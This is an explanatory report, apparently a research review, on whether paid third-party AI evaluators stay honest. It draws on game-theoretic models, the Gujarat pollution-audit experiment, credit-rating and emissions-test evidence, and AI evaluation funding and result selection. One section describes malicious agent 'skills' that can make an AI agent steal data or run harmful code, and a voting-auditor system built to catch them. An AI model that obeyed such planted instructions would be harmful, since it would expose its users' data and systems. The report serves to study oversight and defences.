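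No bounty can meet the same test. A high-quality evaluator that has deterred everyone earns r_h, while a low-quality one earns r_l + g·p_l, so raising the bounty either changes nothing or makes low quality more attractive. Combining the schemes doesn't help much either. Bova and colleagues find that the system still works if 10% of the money is paid as a bounty, but fails at 20%. This is because, if a share m of the 1.2 is a bounty, a high-quality evaluator that has deterred everyone keeps only 1.2(1 − m), which covers its extra cost of 1 only if m is below one-sixth.

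Bova and colleagues have two other objections to bounties. Evaluators could invent or exaggerate violations, particularly when real ones are scarce. And a government could create a bounty without meaning to, for example through a rating system that gives the most trust, and so the most work, to the evaluators that report the most violations. They don't object to the "bug bounties" that software companies offer outsiders for finding flaws, because those companies offer them voluntarily and aren't punished for the flaws found.

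### Where the industry spends its time

The model tests which behaviour prevails among 50 developers and 50 evaluators that learn by imitation. From time to time, a player compares itself with a random peer and may copy it, with a probability that rises with the peer's earnings. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy at random. A single player doing this can change the industry if others copy it. In the last section's model, several firms had to err at once to do so, because firms always moved to their best reply.

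If a new strategy earns Δ more than the old one, the chance that it spreads from one player to all Z players of its kind is

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ) + e^(−2βΔ) + … + e^(−(Z−1)βΔ)),

where β measures how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. A strategy that earns the same as the old one takes over with probability 1/Z, or 2% in a group of 50. This is called neutral drift.

Fudenberg and Imhof showed in 2006 that if experiments are rare enough, each one succeeds or dies out before the next begins. The industry is then almost always in a state where everyone within each group, evaluators or developers, behaves the same way. With two kinds of evaluator and three kinds of developer, there are six such states.

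| Evaluators | Developers | Evaluator's payoff, bounty | Evaluator's payoff, withdrawable payment | Share of time, bounty | Share of time, withdrawable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | Conditionally safe | −1 | 0.2 | 0% | 60% |
| High-quality | Always safe | −1 | 0.2 | 0% | 1% |
| High-quality | Always unsafe | −0.28 | −0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Low-quality | Conditionally safe | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3% |
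| Low-quality | Always safe | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 3% |
| Low-quality | Always unsafe | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |

The shares of time are approximate. They follow from the model's formulas if the race has the payoffs implied by the thresholds above, and if an evaluator that sees a peer whose payoff is 1 higher than its own has a 90% chance of copying it.

Under the bounty, evaluators always do better by lowering their quality, and developers then skip safety. Conditionally safe and always unsafe developers both skip safety when evaluators are low-quality, so the industry drifts between these two types and remains unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would make high quality profitable against always unsafe developers, but the industry would then settle into a mix of conditionally safe developers and low-quality evaluators. An evaluator that improved its quality there would again catch no one, because conditionally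 safe developers act safely under high-quality evaluators.

Under the withdrawable payment, developers are careful a little less than two-thirds of the time. The state with conditionally safe developers and high-quality evaluators doesn't last, because conditionally safe and always safe developers act alike when every evaluator is high-quality, so developers can drift into being always safe. An evaluator can then save 1 by dropping quality and still keep its payment, since there are no violations to miss. Once evaluators are low-quality, developers that skip safety win the race and others copy them. The industry can stay unsafe for a long time before conditional safety drifts back and evaluators benefit from high quality again.

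The payment is also less effective when there are few developers. With about 10 developers instead of 50, chance matters more and developers spread their time more evenly across the strategies. Reducing the number of evaluators to 10 has no effect. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so the result for 50 developers probably overstates what such a payment would achieve.

The result also depends heavily on developers being able to see how good their evaluator is. In the illustrative game, they can't. Suppose the regulator in that game replaced its re-checks with a withdrawable payment g. An evaluator of a careful developer has no violation to miss, so it would keep g whether or not it ran the test, and no payment would be large enough to keep it strict. Unlike a re-check, the payment depends only on violations the evaluator missed, so it deters leniency only if developers are ready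 to exploit that leniency.

### Over-regulation and the comparison with a government inspector

Outside the dilemma zone, Bova and colleagues worry about "over-regulation", or slowing developers down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. In their example, a detection rate of about 60% best matches developers' behaviour to what society prefers, and a higher rate would deter some risks worth taking. Larger payments to evaluators can also cause over-regulation. By the payoffs above, a payment of more than about 2.8 would make high-quality evaluation profitable even against developers that are always unsafe. Evaluators would then keep catching and slowing developers they couldn't deter, including some that society would rather leave alone.

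These conclusions depend on what counts as society's preference. In the basic model it is the sum of the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with large language models, assuming a risk of disaster of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety. They conclude that auditing would mainly over-regulate. By the formula above, caution is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 75%. Few people would accept a 50% risk of disaster in return for faster products if they might be among the victims.

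Bova and colleagues run a version of their model in which disasters also harm outsiders. When that harm is large, for example 20% of the benefit to society of having the new capability as soon as possible, auditing does much more good and over-regulation is no longer an important concern. This makes larger payments and higher detection rates easier to justify.

In the model, a government can also inspect developers itself, with the same detection rate as private evaluators. The government inspector is always high-quality, so developers are careful throughout the dilemma zone. But it also catches and slows unsafe developers when the risk is low, which causes large losses. Private evaluators cause smaller losses because they give up when they can't deter anyone.

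The comparison is less favourable to private evaluators than it looks. It assumes that a government inspector can never decide to stand back, and it uses the basic model, which leaves out harm to the public. If that harm is large, the government's greater success in preventing unsafe behaviour matters more relative to over-regulation. Bova and colleagues describe private auditing and government regulation as complements.

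### What the government has to find out

The withdrawable payment requires the government to discover the unsafe developers that evaluators miss. In the model it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers each failure with probability q. A low-quality evaluator facing conditionally safe developers then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and high quality pays only if g − 1 > g(1 − q), or

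gq > 1.

With a payment of 1.2, the government must discover at least 83% of failures. The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of them, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. Accidents after release would reveal few failures if the main danger is a rare catastrophe. A government that could find 83% of failures on its own would already have much of the ability it was paying evaluators for. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies well.

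A government could also fine evaluators that fail to prevent a disaster. In the model, a large enough fine eliminates low-quality evaluators except where the risks are very low. Bova and colleagues add that good evaluators must rarely have to pay the fine, or nobody will enter the market.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model collusion or regulatory capture. This omission matters because in their main example a developer races for a prize worth 100 per unit of time, while the government pays the evaluator 1.2. The developer could outbid the government with less than 2% of the prize. They suggest that a market of many evaluators is harder to capture than a single regulator, since a developer would struggle to collude with most of them. However, a developer that chooses its own evaluator has to collude with only one.

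### Imitation in the collusion game

The illustrative game does allow collusion, so it can show how learning by imitation affects collusion. In this example, there are again 20 developers and 20 evaluators, with 30% re-checks, and a player who sees a peer earning 1 more than itself copies that peer 60% of the time. As in the model above, players rarely experiment, and a new strategy spreads only if others copy it.

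The industry most easily leaves the honest equilibrium when leniency spreads among evaluators by chance, even though each lenient evaluator loses 0.75. It most easily leaves the collusive equilibrium when care spreads among developers, who each lose 1 by being careful. Both routes pass through a state with careful developers and lenient evaluators, from which the industry can move to either equilibrium. The long-run odds of honesty against collusion are approximately e^(19β(0.75 − 1)), where β is 0.405 and 19 is one less than the number of players on each side. These odds are about 0.15 to 1, so the industry is honest about 13% of the time.

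With 35% re-checks, the evaluator's loss is 1.25, which reverses the odds and makes the industry honest about 87% of the time. The industry is honest more than half the time once the re-check rate passes 32.5%, very close to the one-third found by counting mistakes. The two methods need not agree this closely, because imitation with rare experiments depends almost entirely on the smaller of the two losses in each equilibrium. For instance, a developer's loss of 2 from cutting corners in an honest industry hardly matters, because the industry almost never leaves the honest equilibrium that way.

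### Enforcers who take bribes

In the illustrative game, collusion replaces honest testing. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) finds that bribery can instead help enforcement persist. The paper models a public goods game, in which contributors pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally among the whole group, including free-riders who paid nothing in. Enforcers also contribute, and they pay to maintain a system that fines free-riders. A free-rider sometimes offers an enforcer a bribe to escape the fine, and the enforcer sometimes accepts.

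Without bribes, an enforcer always earns less than a plain contributor, because it bears the cost of enforcement while everyone shares the benefit. Enforcers therefore die out, and free-riders take over. Bribes can cover the cost of enforcement, and they also reduce what free-riders earn. The outcome depends on how much a free-rider loses to an enforcer on average, in fines and bribes, and how much an enforcer gains from a free-rider in bribes. The two amounts can differ because Liu and colleagues let the bribe be worth more or less to the enforcer than it costs the free-rider.

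The table gives five of their examples. Groups have five members, a contribution of 1 becomes 3 in the pot, enforcement costs 0.5 and the fine is 0.5. The averages follow from their formulas.

| Average cost to a free-rider, per enforcer | Average bribe income to an enforcer, per free-rider | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.64 | Stable mix: 56% enforcers, 25% contributors, 20% free-riders |
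| 0.10 | 0.80 | Stable mix: about 80% enforcers, 20% free-riders |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Repeating cycles |
| 0.42 | 0.32 | Cycles with growing swings |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | Everyone free-rides |

The first two examples are identical except that enforcers refuse one bribe in five in the first and none in the second. Plain contributors survive only in the first. When enforcers accept every bribe, free-riders lose so little that plain contributors can't compete with them.

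In each cycle, free-riding becomes profitable when most people contribute. Free-riders then become common, which makes taking bribes from them profitable, so enforcers multiply. Once enforcers have reduced the number of free-riders, there are few bribes to collect, and plain contributors do better than enforcers until free-riding becomes profitable again.

An AI evaluation industry could behave similarly if its income came partly from careless developers. Evaluators would do some real testing and deter some developers from carelessness, but they would have no interest in eliminating it. The comparison is limited because anyone in the model can become an enforcer, and a free-rider does no harm beyond failing to contribute, whereas one unsafe AI model could do a great deal. Liu and colleagues also warn that long-lasting corruption seriously harms an economy, even where some cooperation survives.

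### Inspectors who stop looking

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models inspectors who can't take bribes but can stop inspecting. A citizen decides whether to commit a crime, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Inspectors earn a reward only when they catch someone.

Suppose a crime brings a gain of 4 and a penalty of 10 if an inspector catches it, while an inspection costs the inspector 1 and a catch earns them 4. In the game's only equilibrium, both sides randomise. Citizens commit crimes 25% of the time, which leaves inspectors indifferent between inspecting and not, and inspectors inspect 40% of the time, which leaves citizens indifferent between committing a crime and not. The paradox in the title is that doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 20% but leaves the crime rate at 25%, because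 the crime rate depends only on the inspectors' costs and rewards.

If large groups learn by imitation, crime and inspection rates cycle endlessly, and crime still averages 25% over a cycle. In a finite group, chance eventually ends the cycles by eliminating one of the strategies. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large, because each cycle brought crime close to zero, where chance could eliminate it. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime, because inspectors then tended to settle permanently on inspecting. Crime was most likely to prevail at penalties in between.

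When inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate and not on the penalty. If crime starts above 25%, inspecting is profitable, so all the inspectors take it up and crime disappears. If it starts below 25%, they all give up before crime has grown, and crime then takes over. Evaluators whose income depends on catching unsafe practice could be in the same position in a young AI industry. They would earn too little to stay while unsafe practice is still rare, so none would be left to detect it when it spread.

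These endings are permanent because the simulation assumes that players only copy one another, so a strategy that has died out can never return. But if crime had disappeared and inspectors had stopped looking, a single citizen who tried a crime would profit from it, and others would follow. A high penalty may therefore suppress unsafe behaviour for a long time without ending it permanently.

### Users who check

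Users can also discipline developers by refusing to adopt products that turn out to be unsafe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with a developer repeatedly and decide how often to check on it, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and never check, some never adopt, and some check every time and stop using a product they find to be unsafe. Others check until they have seen enough good behaviour, then check only occasionally. The last group checks until it has seen enough bad behaviour, then stops using the product but still checks it occasionally.

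Users tend to stop checking once all developers are safe, because checking then lowers a user's payoff without telling them anything new. When users never check, an unsafe developer saves the cost of safety and loses only the legal penalty. Safe development can therefore persist among such users only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

A penalty isn't enough in the opposite case, when nobody is adopting. Neither kind of developer then sells anything, but a safe one still pays for safety. Users who adopt and check can break this deadlock, because they leave an unsafe developer after it exploits them once and remain customers of a safe one.

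Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: developers are unsafe and users stay away, developers are unsafe and users adopt anyway, or developers are safe and users adopt. The third outcome requires penalties that exceed the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. They also found that when players learn from their own experience instead of copying others, trust is more robust if several kinds of user coexist.

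The penalty is a fixed number, and the model has no evaluators or regulators who could neglect their work. Users who check a system also always learn the truth. Bashir and colleagues suggest that checking might mean looking up how regulators audited the system. But if the evaluator had colluded with the developer and been lenient, users would find a pass, and they would have to pay for a far more expensive check of their own to learn anything.

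### Auditors who vote

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing system and lists collusion among the attacks it must withstand. "Skills" are packages of instructions and software tools that developers publish for AI agents, and a malicious one can make an agent steal data or run harmful code. A committee of auditors votes on every skill before agents can load it. Auditors earn rewards for their work, but they must deposit digital tokens and lose some of them if they vote against the consensus or if a later review overturns their vote.

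Shen and colleagues report, from a game-theoretic analysis and a 600-round simulation, that honest auditing is the only Nash equilibrium of this arrangement and the dominant strategy in the long run. In their test on 1,079 real skills, the committee was right 97.6% of the time, with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. Its accuracy held up when 20% to 40% of the auditors were colluding.

These results assume that a majority of auditors, weighted by reputation, is honest at any given time, which rules out the outcome in which most auditors approve everything. If most auditors did approve everything, a lone strict auditor who rejected a malicious skill would be voting against the consensus and would lose part of its stake. Lenient auditors would risk a penalty only from the later reviews, which serve the same purpose as re-checks in the illustrative game. Whether honesty could recover from a bad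 start would depend on how often those reviews took place and who carried them out.

The committee removes one cause of leniency because the system assigns the auditors, so a developer can't take its next skill to a more lenient auditor. Many auditors can independently examine a skill, which is a small package of text and code. Frontier AI models would be harder to audit this way because few organisations have the expertise or access to test them.

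## What do studies of paid auditors and noisy games show?

In the models above, fees, lost business and re-checks determine whether evaluators are honest. Economists have measured how these incentives affect people who audit factories, rate bonds and test cars, and have used laboratory games to study how people cope with noise. The best evidence on auditors is in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India.

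### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The formal rules were strict. The state's pollution regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports and cut off water and electricity to plants that filed none, and an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

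The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, followed new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
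- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings agreed with the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

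Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table compares the auditors' reports with the re-checks. Its last row is the share of readings within the legal limit in the auditors' reports minus the share in the re-checks.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
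| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in the air, but the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would presumably attract little attention. The re-checks didn't show the same cluster, as they would have if plants had really been adjusting their emissions to fall just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

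Better auditors might have been keener to work under the new rules, so Duflo and colleagues also looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, not just which firms did the work.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties help to explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator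 threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings below one and a half times the limit.

The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for reporting. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Those plants had polluted heavily before, so Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine.

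### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Some parts might also have failed on their own. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could still have invented the readings. One who was re-checked but still depended on plants for work could have profited from a reputation for leniency.

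The illustrative game gives a similar result. With re-checks alone, the collusive equilibrium persists until the chance of a re-check reaches 55%. If random assignment and central payment also removed the evaluator's fear of losing business and the developer's reward for leniency, an evaluator would do better by being strict whenever the chance of a re-check was above 20%, whatever developers did.

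Duflo and colleagues have some evidence on individual parts of the new rules, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus worked, unless something else changed at those plants at the same time. Auditors that had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there too. Higher income alone seems an unlikely explanation, since audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money either way but reported more truthfully only under the new rules.

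The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds for its ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study the effect of changing who pays without changing who chooses the rater.

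Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers, and then the gap disappeared. They estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out explanations that would have affected both agencies. Some other change at S&P around the same time could still explain the rise, but it would have had to affect the same kinds of bonds.

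However, higher ratings may be no less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the switches at both agencies and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. It argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more private information, and that S&P's higher ratings were therefore better informed. Both accounts could be partly right, since an issuer's money could buy an agency's favour while the relationship also gave it better information.

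### Competition between rating agencies

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, study what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings under different amounts of competition.

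When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the average company's rating was about 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduces the estimate to about one company in nine. Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated "speculative" (riskier) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment-grade" (safer). When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely to default.

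Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. In theory, evaluators whose fees fall close to their costs would also have less reason to protect their reputations. Shopping for the most lenient agency is a less likely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds issued publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays.

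This conclusion is in doubt mainly because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn looked for such reasons and found, for instance, that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profitability or demand for debt. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved industry effects. Results for government bonds are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share, but fell after another agency, DBRS, gained share. The evidence that competition corrupts raters is therefore weaker than Becker and Milbourn's results alone suggest.

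Reputation seems to keep raters honest in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P in a sample from 1997 to 2002. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market with only one rater. They suggest that reputation works best with modest competition. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

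How quickly customers learn the truth may also matter. Becker and Milbourn note that competition appears to improve the work of stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can soon compare their short-term forecasts with what happened. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating, so an inflated rating can go unnoticed for years.

### Drivers who avoid strict testers

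A driver whose car fails an emissions test can often take it to another garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Those with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The illustrative game assumes that evaluators lose business when they fail a model, and these findings are some direct evidence for that assumption.

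In data of this kind, the level of competition may reflect other differences between places. Cars may be newer or better maintained where there are many garages. Drivers there may also find it easier to change garages for any reason, which would make strict testing look more costly to garages than it is. The large number of tests makes the estimates precise but does not remove these problems.

The test results are also suspicious. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sudden drop in the number of results at the legal threshold, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. It is unlikely that so many owners had their cars repaired just in time.

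### Laboratory games with mistakes

Data from real markets rarely show what each side intended or knew. Laboratory experiments can control both. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play the game repeatedly while errors sometimes changed their intended actions. Players cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, as the theory of repeated games suggests. Their strategies still varied widely, which suggests they hadn't fully learned how others were playing. When cooperation was an equilibrium, successful strategies didn't retaliate after a single defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player.

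Patience helps cooperation survive accidental defections. Suppose two players always intend to cooperate but each defects by accident 10% of the time. If both stop cooperating for good after the first defection, cooperation lasts about five rounds on average. If they wait until one of them has defected twice in a row, it lasts about 56 rounds. But a player can exploit this patience by defecting now and then on purpose.

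Fudenberg and colleagues call players who overlook a first defection "lenient", which is unrelated to leniency in evaluators. Cooperation in these experiments also doesn't correspond to honesty, because a developer and an evaluator in the illustrative game earn most by colluding. The habits that sustain cooperation in the laboratory could therefore help them collude. For example, a developer that overlooked one unexpected fail could preserve a profitable arrangement with its evaluator.

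Payoffs can be noisy as well as actions. Bereby-Meyer and Roth made payoffs noisy while letting players see exactly what their partners had done. The noise made players of the repeated game much worse at learning to cooperate. When players met a new opponent each time, noisy payoffs increased cooperation because players were slower to stop cooperating. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that noisy payoffs reduced cooperation in a repeated game.

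These results challenge the simplifying assumption in the stochastic stability calculations that test noise matters only through its effect on average payoffs. Bereby-Meyer and Roth relate their findings to psychological research in which people learn more slowly when rewards are random, even if the average reward is the same. An evaluation industry with noisy tests might therefore take longer to settle into either honesty or collusion than the calculations imply.

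Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that players in a noisy game cooperated more when they could see each other's intentions, even though errors still affected their actions. A regulator can get similar information by re-checking whether an evaluator did the work. This can separate an honest miss from a skipped test, which an accident after release can't do.

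In the experiments with errors in actions, the experimenters introduced the mistakes, but stochastic stability depends on the mistakes people make on their own and on whether they make fewer of them when they have more to lose. In a laboratory coordination game on networks, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that about 96% of choices were best replies to what the other players had just done, and that deviations were less common when they reduced the player's payoff more. This supports the version of the testing game in which firms avoid expensive mistakes. At both re-check rates, the same equilibrium prevailed in that version as in the one where all mistakes are equally likely. Individuals in a laboratory may still be a poor guide to companies, where several people usually take part in important decisions.

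### What transfers to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI evaluators is that auditors respond to the terms on which they work. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under two sets of rules in the same year, though they were measuring the same pollutants. That response doesn't seem specific to pollution, and the evidence from bonds and cars is mostly consistent with it.

To detect dishonesty in Gujarat, re-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors to measure a quantity that everyone could define. A regulator can also repeat an AI test, and in one respect more easily, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change between visits as a factory's emissions do. Repeating the test would show whether the evaluator ran it and reported the result accurately. But if the method fails to bring out a dangerous capability, the repeat will probably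 miss it too.

An honest evaluator and a careful re-checker could easily report very different results if they used different methods. As the GPT-4 Turbo example showed, better scaffolding can greatly raise a model's measured success rate. Paying evaluators for agreement with the re-check, as in Gujarat's second year, could therefore penalise an evaluator for finding more of a model's capability than the re-checker did. This payment rule would reward accuracy only if the re-check was at least as good as the original test.

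The researchers in the Gujarat and emissions studies could also detect manipulation from the pattern of results. They had thousands or millions of readings on a common scale, and false readings clustered below a legal limit. Evaluators test far fewer frontier AI models, often with different methods, so lenient evaluators would be much harder to detect from their results.

More truthful reports may not make developers more careful. Gujarat's plants reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties. A developer has less reason to respond to a bad evaluation if it can still release the model without losing customers or facing legal consequences.

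Choosing who pays may involve a harder trade-off for AI than it did for pollution. An auditor can sample a plant's wastewater without understanding much about its business, but an AI evaluator may need the developer's help to test a model properly. If the 2014 study of bond ratings is right that payment by issuers improved the flow of private information, an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid could be more independent but less well informed. Duflo and colleagues raise a related problem in financial auditing, where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's books. They suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Auditors would then have to learn new books less often, but they and their clients would also have more time to develop the kind of relationship that random assignment is meant to prevent.

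## What does the evidence from AI evaluation show?

No one has assigned AI evaluators to developers at random or re-checked their work on the scale of the Gujarat experiment. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that developers and evaluators publish about their own arrangements. Other evidence comes from a few well-documented cases and some simulations in which language models play the organisations.

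Much of this evidence concerns evaluators' dependence on developers for things they need, such as money or access. Some of it concerns selective disclosure, where the public sees only part of the results. Neither amounts to leniency or collusion, since a dependent evaluator can still be strict and a developer can mislead the public by selecting from honest results.

### Who runs and funds the tests

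When developers release a major model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes how it was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to assess. The evaluators' funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

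In about two-thirds of these evaluations, the developer tested its own model, so there was no outside evaluator to be strict or lenient. In the rest, many of the same organisations work together repeatedly. Repeated dealings can support either honesty or collusion, so we can't tell from the funding map which prevails.

The map also depends on what developers chose to cite. The 519 would not include an awkward test that a developer left out of its system card, or an evaluation that ended early. Evaluators often can't fill these gaps. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with on an unreleased model, and they refer to such work by codename.

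Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the amounts of large donations to Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models. About $48 million of the roughly $50 million itemised came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with, but it gives no amounts for that work, so readers can't work out what share of its income comes from companies whose models it tests.

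### OpenAI and FrontierMath

One of Epoch's projects with OpenAI was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. OpenAI's funding of it became the subject of a public dispute in January 2025. Epoch lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. It has also used FrontierMath to evaluate a system built by Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's competitors.

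A developer that helps to pay for a benchmark may learn what it rewards before other developers do. The developer could then prepare its models for the benchmark, and their scores would overstate their general ability even if the evaluator marked every answer correctly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites FrontierMath as a real case in which a sponsor may have had this head start.

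Epoch's stated policy is to disclose any research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. When deciding whether to take on a project, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. These commitments address secrecy and interference, but they don't remove the head start a developer can get from access to the data.

The FrontierMath case therefore shows dependence and a risk of unequal access, but it isn't evidence of leniency. The developer's incentives also differ from those in a safety test, because a high mathematics score is good publicity, while a high score on a test of dangerous skills may delay a release.

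Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can benefit from alarming results, since a model that could help with cyberattacks is evidently a capable one. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. An evaluator that depends on a developer might then exaggerate a danger to please it, so we can't assume that dependence always biases evaluators towards passing a model.

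### Choosing the best of several results

Developers can also influence results by choosing which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by which answers its users prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. According to Dave and colleagues, the paper's simulations show that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

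The gain arises because every score includes some luck, and the best of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. If N equally good variants have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed the average by roughly σ√(2 ln N). For 20 variants, this formula gives 2.4 standard deviations, but it overestimates when N is small, and the exact figure is about 1.9. That is still a large advantage over a competitor that submits one model.

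This is selective disclosure by the developer, made possible by the leaderboard's rules. It doesn't require the leaderboard to misreport a single vote.

Selection could do more damage in safety testing. In the illustrative game, a strict evaluator passes 40% of unsafe models. If a developer could quietly obtain three independent tests and publish only the best result, an unsafe model would have a 78% chance of passing at least once. The developer would then earn 7.8 on average by cutting corners, compared with 7.0 by taking care, so the honest equilibrium would disappear even though every evaluator was strict. With only two tests, the developer would still earn more by taking care.

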